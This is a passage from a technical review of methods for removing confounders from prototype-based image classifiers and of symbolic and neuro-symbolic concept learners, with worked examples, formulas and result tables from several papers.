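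Bontempelli and colleagues object that such marks apply to one image at a time. An outline of the bird in one photograph does not show where the bird is in the next, so people may have to mark many photographs. Outlines also cannot exclude a confounder on the object itself, as with the grey cubes in CLEVR-Hans.

### Forbidding a concept

In ProtoPDebug, Bontempelli and colleagues' method, a person judges each prototype by looking at the training images that activate it most, with the matching regions highlighted. If a region shows a confounder, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation, encodes it and adds the encoding to a list of forbidden concepts. The person can forbid the concept for one class or for all classes. Snow, for example, may help in recognising winter scenes but be misleading for telling dogs from wolves. The person can also add good prototypes to a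 list of valid concepts.

ProtoPDebug then trains the network with ProtoPNet's usual losses and two additional ones:

forgetting loss = average over classes of the highest activation between any prototype of the class and any concept forbidden for it

remembering loss = −(average over classes of the lowest activation between any prototype of the class and any concept valid for it)

In the auklet example, suppose the two prototypes lie at squared distances of 0.01 and 4 from the forbidden square. Their activations are 4.61 and 0.22, and the forgetting loss for this class is the higher of the two, 4.61. Training can reduce the loss by moving the first prototype away. If the head prototype moves to a squared distance of 1 from the square, its activation rises to 0.69 and may become the higher of the two, in which case the loss penalizes the head prototype instead. Deletion doesn't protect against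 this because it leaves no record of what the person rejected.

The remembering loss is meant to keep the network from losing its good prototypes. But as written, the formula rewards every prototype of a class for matching every valid concept, which could make the prototypes more alike.

After training, the person inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until they find no more confounders.

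In the first version of the paper, Bontempelli and colleagues tested the losses on five bird species. They added a coloured square at a random position in each training photograph of three species, using a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. ProtoPDebug received one example of each square, and IAIA-BL received outlines for three photographs or for 5%, 20% or all of them.

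ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares. With three outlines, IAIA-BL did no better than an uncorrected ProtoPNet, and even with outlines for every photograph it was less accurate than the network trained without squares. Better tuning might narrow this gap. Bontempelli and colleagues found that other weights for the pixel penalty gave inconsistent results, so they used the one from the original mammogram study.

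These squares are an easy case for ProtoPDebug because all the squares for a species have the same colour and size, so one cut-out represents them well. Even so, the network sometimes learned a different confounder, the water around the birds, which nobody had forbidden.

### One confounder after another

Natural backgrounds are harder to forbid because they are numerous and varied. To find species for which the background matters, Bontempelli and colleagues compared ProtoPNets trained on whole photographs with ProtoPNets trained on the birds alone, testing both on photographs with swapped backgrounds. They then applied ProtoPDebug to the five most affected species.

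At first, the network learned prototypes of branches for two species and of sky for another. After the first correction, most of these did not return, but new confounders appeared, such as a chain that replaced the branches for one species. The prototypes passed inspection after two rounds of correction.

The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62 out of 1. Bontempelli and colleagues also measured the share of each prototype's activation that fell on the bird. Averaged over all ten prototypes, this share rose from 0.72 to 0.88. The published summary gives a starting value of 0.68, which averages only one prototype per species. The F1 score rose from 0.67 to 0.83 for one species but fell from 0.77 to 0.75 for another.

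Correction produced a larger gain in a test on recognising COVID-19 from chest X-rays, where the confounders were not artificial. The network trained on 250 positive and 7,390 negative X-rays, many of which had annotations or traces of the imaging process that correlated with the diagnosis. The 597 positive and 1,147 negative test images came from different collections. Over several rounds of correction, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

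This is a large relative improvement but still a poor result. If the score refers to the positive class, a classifier that labelled every test image positive would reach about 0.51. In the later version of the paper, Bontempelli and colleagues add an online experiment with laypeople and report that the feedback was simple to give and effective.

*But that's not why* (Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar method on all 200 bird species. When the user rejects a prototype, the program stores a copy of it as an "antitype". Training then adds a penalty that pushes the prototypes away from every antitype. The penalty uses ProtoPNet's activation formula, scaled to equal 1 when a prototype and an antitype coincide. At a squared distance of 1, it falls to about 0.08 if ε is 0.0001. Another term keeps the prototypes within the range of values that the encoder can produce, since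 a prototype could otherwise move away from the antitypes to a place where there are no image patches.

The user in this experiment was a program that rejected a prototype only if its picture did not overlap the bird at all. On average, it rejected 206 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes. After the first round, between 38 and 77 prototypes still showed only background, but none showed the same patch as before. Removing them all took five rounds and about 350 rejections.

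| Correction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8 |
| Delete the background prototypes and retrain the class weights | 77.6 |
| Five rounds of revision with antitypes, then retrain the class weights | 74.9 |

Revision changed the prototypes more than deletion did, raising the number that lay at least 75% on the bird from 1,077 to 1,583. The revised network's lower accuracy is hard to interpret because the test photographs also have natural backgrounds. Using water to recognise seabirds makes a network more accurate on such photographs, so a correction that stops it from using the water lowers its accuracy. To find out whether the revised network is better at recognising the birds themselves, one would have to test it on swapped backgrounds, as Bontempelli and colleagues did when they selected their species.

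### Learning which prototypes people prefer

Looking through 2,000 prototypes in every round takes time. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) collected ratings once and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Six online workers rated each of 700 pairs of a photograph and a prototype from 1 to 5, mainly by how well the highlighted region overlapped the bird. The researchers used 500 of these pairs for training.

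The reward model learns from comparisons between rated pairs. With 500 ratings, there are up to 124,750 comparisons, but the researchers discarded those between pairs with similar ratings and trained on about 49,000. In comparisons among the 200 remaining pairs, the model chose the higher-rated pair 90% of the time.

Their method, R3, then changes the prototypes in two ways. First, it moves each low-scoring prototype to increase the following sum over the training photographs of its class:

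r₁ / (100d₁² + 1) + r₂ / (100d₂² + 1) + …

Here r is the predicted reward for the prototype on a photograph, and d is the prototype's distance from the nearest patch in that photograph. The sum grows most when the prototype approaches patches with a high reward. But if a prototype shows only branches, the nearest patch in every photograph is also a branch with a low reward, so the prototype hardly moves. R3 therefore replaces the worst prototypes with randomly chosen patches that have a high enough average reward. It also replaces duplicates.

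After these changes, the encoder and class weights are still adapted to the old prototypes, and accuracy drops sharply. The last step is to retrain the network with ProtoPNet's original losses. The table shows results for the version with ten prototypes per species. The last two columns measure how much of the prototypes' strongest activation lies on the bird.

| Encoder | Accuracy before (%) | After changing the prototypes (%) | After retraining (%) | Activation on the bird before (%) | After retraining (%) |
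|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 | 71.5 | 83.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 54.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 89.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

The last step has no forgetting loss, so the network could have started relying on the background again, but it mostly did not on these photographs. A confounder that identifies a species perfectly, like the blue square, would be a harder test because retraining would strongly favor using it.

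Li, Netzorg and colleagues also report that the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60. This is weaker evidence than the overlap with the bird, because R3 used the same reward model to choose the prototypes. They conclude that accuracy and interpretability conflict only while a network has spurious features. The accuracy gains are consistent with this, but further training alone may account for part of them.

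The ratings limit what the reward model can learn. The workers judged one photograph at a time, so the ratings don't show whether a prototype matches a head in one photograph and a wing in the next. Workers may also give low ratings to subtle features, such as texture, that look confusing but help identify the species.

A prototype that matches both heads and wings can be split instead of deleted. *Personalized Interpretability* presents YoursProtoP, a method that does this in a PIP-Net. It copies the prototype with its class weights, then trains only the original and the copy so that each comes to represent one of the two concepts. To find prototypes to split, it looks for those whose best-matching patches form separate groups of similar encodings. If one group showed bird heads and the other blue squares, a person could split the prototype and delete only the one that matches squares.

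### Choosing new class weights

The methods that retrain the network all make the person wait for the result, and none guarantees that the correction will hold. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by preparing a set of good networks in advance. When a person rejects a prototype, the paper's system, Proto-RSet, searches the set for a network that does not use that prototype.

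The networks in the set have the same encoder and prototypes and differ only in their class weights. Each prototype has a weight for its own class and zero weight for all others. Let w be the list of weights and w* the list with the lowest training loss. The set contains every w whose loss is at most a chosen limit θ. A set like this, of different models that perform about equally well, is usually called a Rashomon set.

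Calculating the exact loss for every possible w would take too long, so Donnelly and colleagues use an approximation that works near w*:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss curves when one weight changes, and its other entries measure how the effects of two weights interact. The formula has no term for the slope because the slope is zero at the minimum. The weights that satisfy the limit are those for which

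(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2 (θ − loss(w*))

With two weights, they fill an ellipse centred on w*. With more weights, they fill an ellipsoid, the same shape in more dimensions.

Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero. The points where that weight is zero form a plane, or a line if there are only two weights. If the plane cuts through the ellipsoid, every point in the overlap is a network that does not use the prototype and stays within the limit. The overlap is an ellipsoid with one fewer dimension, so a person can remove another prototype in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, Proto-RSet reports that removing the prototype would exceed the limit.

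Suppose there are two prototypes, with w* = (1, 1) and H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. If a and b are the changes to the two weights, the formula gives an increase in loss of a² + ab + b². Removing the first prototype requires a = −1, which gives an increase of 1 − b + b². The smallest possible increase is 0.75, at b = 0.5.

| Weights | Increase in loss | Within an allowance of 0.8? | Within an allowance of 0.5? |
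|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | No | No |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| (0, 0) | 3 | No | No |

With an allowance of 0.8, setting only the first weight to zero fails, but the removal succeeds if the second weight also rises to 1.5. Any second weight between about 1.28 and 1.72 would work. With an allowance of 0.5, no second weight works, so Proto-RSet rejects the removal.

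The second prototype can compensate for the first because the entry of 1 in H links their effects. If that entry were zero, the smallest increase would be 1, and the removal would fail even with an allowance of 0.8. A positive entry typically means that the two prototypes belong to the same class and tend to activate on the same images. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' networks, removing a prototype of the least auklet raised the weight of another prototype of that species from 5.0 to 9.0. This compensation could be harmful if both prototypes match the same confounder, such as the blue square, because removing one would increase the network's reliance on the other until the person removed that one too.

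Limiting each prototype to one weight also saves memory. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, a full final layer has 400,000 weights, so H has 160 billion entries, which take up 0.64 terabytes at four bytes each. With one weight per prototype, H has four million entries and takes up 16 megabytes. Donnelly and colleagues give 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, which are eight times as large, apparently because they are in bits.

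A person can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight, for example because it shows a feature that experts rely on. The part of the ellipsoid that meets this requirement is not itself an ellipsoid, which makes it difficult to remove more prototypes afterwards, so Proto-RSet applies these requirements last.

Donnelly and colleagues tested removing prototypes on three photo datasets, with six encoders each. They usually set the limit 10% above the lowest loss. Preparing the set always took less than 20 minutes, and each removal took at most a few seconds. When they removed up to 100 random prototypes, test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

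Fixing the rejected prototypes' weights at zero and retraining all the others was about as accurate as Proto-RSet. Proto-RSet's main advantages over this method are that it is faster and warns the user when removing a prototype would considerably reduce accuracy. A third method penalised the rejected prototypes' weights during retraining without fixing them at zero. Many of these weights stayed above zero, so the network kept using prototypes the person had rejected.

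Networks without prototypes can also be edited by approximation. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how a concept bottleneck's parameters would differ if a concept had been absent from the training labels. The estimate requires a fixed number of parameters, but removing a concept changes that number, so the method keeps the concept's parameters at zero during the calculation and deletes them afterwards.

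### Removing coloured squares with Proto-RSet

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether people without training could use Proto-RSet. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, using a different colour for each species, but left the validation photographs unchanged. They recruited participants online and asked them to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square.

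The study included 31 participants. The researchers excluded another 20 who finished the task but found too few of the obvious cases or removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. The results therefore apply to people who had shown that they could do the task reasonably well.

The participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, and the whole task took 33.6 minutes. The researchers then gave the same removals to three other methods. The table shows averages and standard deviations.

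| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalise the weights and retrain the final layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet needed about 1/45 of ProtoPDebug's computing time, and its accuracy varied much less. ProtoPDebug's average change in accuracy was slightly better, but the spread of 10.4 points means it greatly improved some networks and damaged others. The participants marked only bad prototypes, so ProtoPDebug was apparently given no valid concepts to retain, which may have made its results less stable.

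The researchers had found only 27 clearly confounded prototypes among the network's 1,509, so by this standard the participants removed about three times as many as necessary. Nearly all the extra ones came from photographs with squares, because the researchers had excluded anyone who removed more than two prototypes from other photographs. The remaining participants may have rejected prototypes whose pictures merely included part of a square. The stable accuracy suggests that such mistakes do little harm in a network with this many prototypes.

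Donnelly and colleagues examined the removals of one participant who had found all 27. By a looser standard, which counted any prototype with a square covering most of its picture, 7 confounded prototypes remained in the Proto-RSet network and 21 in the ProtoPDebug network, even though the latter had trained with the forgetting loss. The participant could have removed the 7 by selecting them, but with ProtoPDebug, selecting a prototype does not guarantee that it will disappear.

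However, Proto-RSet did not make the network better at recognising birds. The validation photographs contained no squares, so accuracy on them should have risen if the network had learned more about the birds in place of the squares. Proto-RSet cannot learn new features because it only changes the class weights. ProtoPDebug can, because it retrains the encoder, but its results are much less predictable.

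### When Proto-RSet rejects a removal

Donnelly and colleagues also used Proto-RSet on a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions into seven types. They wanted to remove ten of its 21 prototypes because each either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine but rejected the removal of the other. Test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0% with the remaining 12 prototypes. When the researchers removed the tenth prototype anyway and then repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

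The researchers got around the rejection by adding prototypes. Proto-RSet can choose random patches from the training images, add them to the network as new prototypes and recalculate the ellipsoid. The researchers added 25 such patches, nine of which mainly showed the background. Removing these nine and all ten original targets left a network with 27 prototypes and the same 70.4% accuracy as at the start. The tenth prototype had therefore been essential only because the network had no good substitute for it.

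A rejection does not prove that a prototype represents a genuine feature, because the limit applies to the training loss. If every training photograph of an auklet has a blue square, a prototype for the square greatly lowers that loss, so Proto-RSet may reject its removal. For the study with coloured squares, Donnelly and colleagues raised the limit to 20% above the lowest loss because they considered the training loss less reliable on confounded data. Test images from the same source can have the same confounders, so even the drop to 57.9% may partly result from removing a shortcut.

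The paper's claims of guaranteed performance need the same qualification. Proto-RSet guarantees that a removed prototype has a weight of zero and that the estimated training loss stays within the limit. However, the estimate becomes less reliable as the weights move away from w*. Test accuracy held up in the experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in other cases.

The guarantee also does not cover the encoder, which still responds to squares. A prototype that shows a wing may activate partly because of a square outside the highlighted region, and a person looking at the prototype's picture would have no reason to remove it. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes the same problem in concept bottlenecks, where the remaining concepts can carry information about a deleted one.

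The CBDebug method uses the activations of the rejected concepts to estimate which training images contain the confounder. It then gives more weight to images that break the link between the confounder and the class, and retrains the model. Suppose there are 100 auklets and 100 albatrosses, and 90 of the auklets but only ten of the albatrosses have a blue square. Giving auklets without a square and albatrosses with one nine times the weight of the other images makes squares equally common in both classes, so the square no longer helps to tell the two birds apart. But if all 100 auklets have a square, there are none without one to give more weight to, and the developer has to find new photographs.

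## Comparison with symbolic concept learners

Symbolic concept learners represent concepts as explicit symbols, rules or programs. If a classifier used a written rule for auklets, such as "has a crest or a blue square", a person could edit it by deleting "or a blue square". With ProtoPDebug or Proto-RSet, the person has to look through pictures of prototypes to find the ones that match a blue square. Most symbolic concept learners still need a neural network to turn the image into symbols, so researchers call them neuro-symbolic.

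### What rules and prototypes can express

"All objects have the same colour" is easy to write as a rule:

for all objects a and b in the scene, colour(a) = colour(b)

A single prototype cannot represent the rule, which covers scenes with any number of objects in any colour. Suppose every scene contains two objects, each red or blue, and the encoder outputs the share of red objects. Scenes with two red objects are encoded as 1 and scenes with two blue objects as 0, so the prototype, their average, is 0.5. But a scene with one red and one blue object, which breaks the rule, is also encoded as 0.5.

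One prototype per colour would solve this problem, but more complex concepts need many more prototypes. With CLEVR's eight colours and three shapes, "all objects have the same colour and the same shape" would need 24. Relations such as "the cube is left of the sphere" depend on how objects are arranged, whatever they look like. ProtoPNet cannot represent "exactly three grey objects", because it keeps only each prototype's highest activation. It can approximate "no grey object" by giving a grey prototype a negative class weight, but strong matches to other prototypes can outweigh that prototype's contribution. A rule can express each of these concepts exactly.

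Rules do worse with things that are hard to describe, such as the mottled, flaking bark of a plane tree. A rule for this bark would need words like "mottled" and "flaking", and the system would need a detector for each. A prototype network can instead store the encodings of a few photographs of the bark. This works if the encoder places other patches of the same bark near those encodings, even when nobody can say what the patches have in common.

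### Learning programs from example scenes

*Pix2Code* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns a concept by writing a program. Given some images that show the concept and some that do not, the system searches for a program that tells them apart.

Pix2Code first uses a pretrained neural network, the object extractor, to turn each image into a list of objects. The extractor describes each object with whole numbers, four for the corners of the box around it and one for each attribute, such as colour or shape. Wüst and colleagues call the concept learning unsupervised, but they trained the extractor on images with labelled boxes and attributes. Pix2Code therefore learns how to combine colours and shapes that the extractor already recognises.

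The system builds its programs from a library of operations. At the start, the library contains basic operations such as "for all", "exists", "and", "or" and a test for equality. In simplified form, the program for "all objects are cubes" is:

for all objects a in the scene, shape(a) = cube

A second neural network, the code model, predicts from the examples which operations are likely to be useful. The search then extends the most promising partial programs one operation at a time.

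The library and the code model improve each other in alternating phases. In the wake phase, Pix2Code searches for programs that solve its training tasks. In the sleep phase, it trains the code model on the best programs it found. In the dreaming phase, it generates new programs with matching scenes as extra training data for the code model. It also adds frequently used pieces of programs to the library as new operations. For example, many programs might check whether all objects share a given attribute value. Once this check is a single operation, the program for "all objects are purple and all objects are spheres" only has to use it twice.

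Wüst and colleagues compared Pix2Code with a neural network on two collections of artificial scenes, Kandinsky patterns (flat shapes) and CURI (three-dimensional objects like those in CLEVR). CURI also has eight tests in which the concepts combine familiar parts in ways that did not occur in training. The table gives average accuracy on new images, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Neural network (%) | Pix2Code (%) |
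|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky patterns | 59.7 | 90.1 |
| CURI, random selection of concepts | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| CURI, new combinations (median of eight tests) | 67.7 | 76.6 |
| CURI, counting (one of the eight tests) | 62.2 | 55.5 |

Pix2Code reports a score of 50% for any task where the search found no program in time. The published figures imply that the search found a program for about 93% of the Kandinsky tasks but only 68% of the randomly selected CURI tasks. The neural network always gives an answer, even if it is a poor one.

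Programs helped most when the number of objects changed. CURI's original scenes contain two to five objects. On "all objects are cubes", the neural network's accuracy fell from 77% on the original scenes to 56% on scenes with ten, while Pix2Code's stayed at 100%. However, both systems received the true object descriptions, so this test does not show whether Pix2Code can recognise ten objects in an image.

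### Reading and revising programs

A readable program can reveal that the system has learned the wrong concept even when its accuracy is perfect. One CURI concept requires three blue objects and at least one other object. Pix2Code's program accepted any scene with at least three blue objects, because the negative examples included no scene containing three blue objects and nothing else, yet it classified every test image correctly. Someone who compared the program with the intended concept could notice that it didn't require a fourth object. The test score and pictures of correctly classified scenes would not reveal this.

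Pix2Code's programs are not easy to read because they are in lambda calculus, a notation made of nested functions, which Wüst and colleagues admit is not very natural for people. They used GPT-4 to translate seven programs into sentences such as "All objects are cubes". Anyone who relies on such a translation has to trust that it is accurate.

To revise Pix2Code, a person can remove, add or rewrite operations in the library, or retrain the code model to favour some operations over others. Wüst and colleagues tested removing and adding operations. In one test, the concept was "all objects are metal and there is one cube", but every object in the example images was also cyan. Pix2Code did poorly on new images with other colours. The researchers then removed "colour", "cyan" and all the learned operations that used them, and accuracy rose to 100%. The test involved only one confounded concept,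 and the edited library cannot express concepts that depend on colour, such as "all objects are cyan".

In the other test, the researchers added operations that count the objects with a given property, and accuracy on the counting concepts rose from 55.5% to almost 90%. The researchers knew that all these concepts involved counting, so the result shows how much a missing operation can affect accuracy, but not how easily a user would discover what is missing.

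### Correcting a model with logical statements

The older Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (Mao and colleagues, 2019) used an object detector to divide a scene into objects before reasoning about them. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer and colleagues replaced the detector with slot attention, which let them train the whole system together and show which part of the image each object slot describes.

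In one symbolic concept learner, a slot attention network trained on labelled CLEVR scenes produces a table with a row for each object and a column for each attribute value, such as *grey* or *cube*. A second neural network predicts the class from this table. The concepts are therefore explicit symbols, but the rule that combines them is hidden in the second network's weights.

To find out which symbols affect the answer, Stammer and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients. It raises all the entries in the table from zero to their actual values and records how strongly the class score responds to each one along the way:

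importance of an entry = its value × the average slope of the class score with respect to that entry

Suppose the score is 0.8 × grey + 0.2 × cube, and both entries are 1. The importance is then 0.8 for grey and 0.2 for cube. A person who knows that the class requires a large cube of any colour would see that the model relies too much on grey.

The person can respond with a logical statement about one image, one class or the whole data set. The program turns the statement into a table that marks which entries should or should not matter, and further training penalises importance scores that conflict with the table. Unlike the outlines in the earlier CLEVR-Hans experiment, a statement can rule out the cube's colour without ruling out the cube itself.

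Before any correction, this model scored 98.6% on the three-class validation images and 81.7% on the test images. Its test score was higher than the standard image network's (70.3%), but it relied on the confounders too. When the simulated user supplied the true rules for all the classes, test accuracy rose to 91.3% on the three-class version and from 91.0% to 95.0% on the seven-class version. However, a developer who can write down the complete rules could use them directly as the classifier.

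A more realistic test used only the statement that grey should never affect the answer. Accuracy on the class with the misleading grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which implies that accuracy on the other two classes fell from about 96% to 83%. Enforcing the statement through training apparently caused this drop, even though the statement was correct for every class. The retrained model may have started to assign some images from those two classes to the first class.

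### Right answers from wrong concepts

The object extractors in both systems learned the meaning of symbols such as "grey" from labels. Labelling every object is expensive, so developers often supply only the rules and the correct final answers, and the network has to learn the concepts from these. It may then satisfy the rules and give the right answers while using the wrong concepts, which Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

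Suppose a network has to recognise two handwritten digits, and a fixed rule adds them. The training data include the sums 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12, but no labels for the individual digits. The network could read the digits as follows:

| Digit in the image | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit the network reports | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The network would then calculate 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12. All the sums are right, although it reports every even digit as odd. The mistake appears only with a new pair, such as 0 and 2, for which the network would give 4.

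Marconato and colleagues give an example with more serious consequences. A self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Because both require the same action, the network can classify every pedestrian as a red light and the car will still stop correctly. If developers then add a rule that lets the car drive on in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, it may hit people it has mistaken for red lights. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) likewise describes the error as appearing when later tasks reuse the concepts.

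Checking the rules for shortcuts in advance is difficult. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable roles of pedestrians and red lights. It proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Finding the smallest change to the rules that would remove the shortcuts is also computationally hard.

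### Using labelled prototypes against shortcuts

A few labelled examples can rule out many of these wrong readings. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give each concept a prototype, calculated as the mean of its encoded examples, as in few-shot classifiers. The network then works out the probability that an image x shows concept c:

p(c | x) = e^(−d²(x, c)) / (sum of e^(−d²(x, k)) over all alternatives k)

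Here d is the distance between the image's encoding and a prototype. The network is trained both to classify any labelled examples that were not used to calculate the prototypes and to satisfy the rules on the unlabelled images.

Suppose a training pair shows a 0 and a 6, and each image lies at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for its correct digit. The first image lies at a squared distance of 5 from the prototype for 1, and the second is equally far from the prototype for 5. Both 0 + 6 and 1 + 5 satisfy the rule, but the correct reading is e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely. Training on the rule changes the encodings in proportion to these probabilities, so it mainly strengthens the correct reading.

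An ordinary softmax classifier also favours the reading that is already more likely. But its output weights can change freely, so early in training that reading may be wrong. In the prototype model, labelled examples keep each prototype matched to images of the right digit.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia added prototypes to several existing neuro-symbolic systems and tested them on three tasks:

- In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network adds pairs of handwritten digits. The training pairs contain either two even digits or two odd digits, and the test uses new pairs. The researchers labelled one image of each digit.
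- In Kand-Logic, the network decides whether three pictures follow the same pattern of shapes or colours. The researchers again labelled one example of each concept.
- In BDD-OIA, the network chooses a car's action from a dashboard photograph and identifies the reasons for it, such as a red light or an obstacle. The researchers used 126 photographs with labels for 21 reasons.

The table shows the results for DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The middle column shows the results when the researchers pretrained an ordinary network without prototypes on the same labelled examples. For the digits and shapes, they also gave this network more than 150 altered copies of the examples.

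| Task and measure | Rules and answers only (%) | With pretraining (%) | With prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd: digits correct | 8 | 64 | 97 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd: sums correct | 87 | 95 | 98 |
| Kand-Logic: shapes and colours correct | 39 | 92 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic: answers correct | 50 | 81 | 99 |
| BDD-OIA: F1 score for reasons | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| BDD-OIA: actions correct | 77 | 71 | 63 |

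The first column confirms that high accuracy on the sums can conceal shortcuts. DeepProbLog got 87% of the sums right but only 8% of the digits. Another system, which used a penalty called semantic loss, got 99% of the sums right and also only 8% of the digits.

Much of the improvement comes from having any labels at all. On Kand-Logic, pretrained models recognised the concepts almost as well as models with prototypes, although prototypes gave much better final answers. On MNIST-EvenOdd, repeating the pretraining before every pass through the data raised digit accuracy to 95% with semantic loss and 84% with DeepProbLog, but only to 27% with a third system. Prototypes reached at least 95% with all three, so their main advantage on this task is consistent accuracy across systems.

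The method also needs examples of nearly every concept. In Kand-Logic, leaving one concept without an example lowered DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 94% to 65%, and leaving two without examples lowered it to 42%.

The driving results are much weaker. The F1 score doubled but remained very low, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the network chose the right action less often. Some reasons occur in fewer than 1% of the training photographs. The labels also depend on more than appearance, so an encoding of what a pedestrian looks like cannot determine whether the data set lists a pedestrian as a reason. For example, if a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that is waiting at a red light, the data set does not list the pedestrian, because the light is the reason for stopping.

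Other researchers try to prevent shortcuts without prototypes. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) encodes the rules and constraints in a single matrix that the network can use during training. Takemura and Inoue conclude that how a system connects its neural and symbolic parts strongly affects whether it learns shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues consider mitigating shortcuts without many labels an open problem.

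### Choosing between prototypes and rules

The two approaches have different costs and fail in different ways:

| | Prototype-based learners | Symbolic learners |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | From none to labels for classes or concepts | Usually labelled objects, written rules or both |
| Expressive power | Visual similarity, including kinds that are hard to name | Relations, counts, negation and "for all", within a fixed vocabulary |
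| What a person inspects | Pictures, which can be ambiguous | Rules, whose words may not mean what they seem to |
| Reach of one correction | Images that match the prototype | Every rule or program that uses the symbol |
| Effect of wrong perception | Often a gradual change in the score | One wrong symbol can reverse the answer |

Symbolic learners need most of their supervision at the beginning, to establish the vocabulary. After that, they can learn a new concept from a few examples. Wüst and colleagues also tested Pix2Code on everyday photographs, where it learned "there is a dog or a cat" from 25 example images with 93% accuracy. But if a new concept needs a word that the extractor lacks, someone has to label more objects. A user of the Neural Concept Binder could instead store a few examples under a new symbol, if the encoder already separates them from other objects.

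A written rule is easier to check than a picture if its words are reliable. In the driving example, someone can read "stop because of a red light" and find the rule sensible, but still misunderstand what the network has recognised. Inspecting a neuro-symbolic system therefore requires checking both the rule and the images that activate its words, as one would with a prototype.

Correcting a symbol usually affects more of a model's behaviour than correcting a prototype. Removing "cyan" from Pix2Code's library affects every concept it learns afterwards, whereas deleting a ProtoPNet prototype mainly affects one class. Shared prototypes reduce this difference. Merging two colour symbols in the Neural Concept Binder changes how it describes every object of those colours.

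Perception errors are especially harmful to rules about many objects. If an extractor recognises each cube correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it recognises every cube in only 60% of scenes with ten cubes. In the other 40%, the program for "all objects are cubes" gives the wrong answer, even though the program is correct. On everyday photographs, Pix2Code was 89% to 93% accurate on concepts about whether dogs, cats or people were present, but only 68% accurate on "there are three people", where missing one person can change the answer. Wüst and colleagues suggest giving the programs probabilities instead of definite symbols.

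Stammer and colleagues found further evidence that perception limits such systems even when the rules are complete. Correction with the full class rules brought the second network's test accuracy close to 100% when they gave it the true object descriptions, compared with 91.3% when it used the slot attention network's descriptions.

### Fuzzy rules from a medical model

Several systems use both prototypes and rules, because prototypes help with perception while rules help combine concepts. The Neural Concept Binder turns stored encodings into symbols that a Sudoku program can use, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia put prototypes beneath existing rules. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) derives both the prototypes and the rules from the latent space of a pretrained model for images of the digestive tract.

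They leave the model itself unchanged. It divides an image into 196 patches and encodes each as 384 numbers. A clustering algorithm groups the encodings of patches from normal and abnormal images separately, and the centre of each cluster becomes a prototype. The system compares every new patch with all the prototypes:

similarity = 1 − (distance to this prototype) / (sum of the distances to all prototypes)

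It then rescales the similarities to lie between 0 and 1 and describes them as low, medium or high. These terms are fuzzy, meaning that a similarity can belong to a term to some degree. If medium is centred on 0.5 and high on 0.9, for example, a similarity of 0.8 might count as 75% high and 25% medium. The resulting rules have this form:

IF similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is high AND similarity to normal prototype 1 is low, THEN the patch is abnormal

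The system multiplies each similarity by its degree of membership in the best-fitting term, averages the products over each class's prototypes, and chooses the class with the higher average. In the example, a similarity of 0.8 contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The system then takes a vote across the patches to decide whether the whole image is abnormal.

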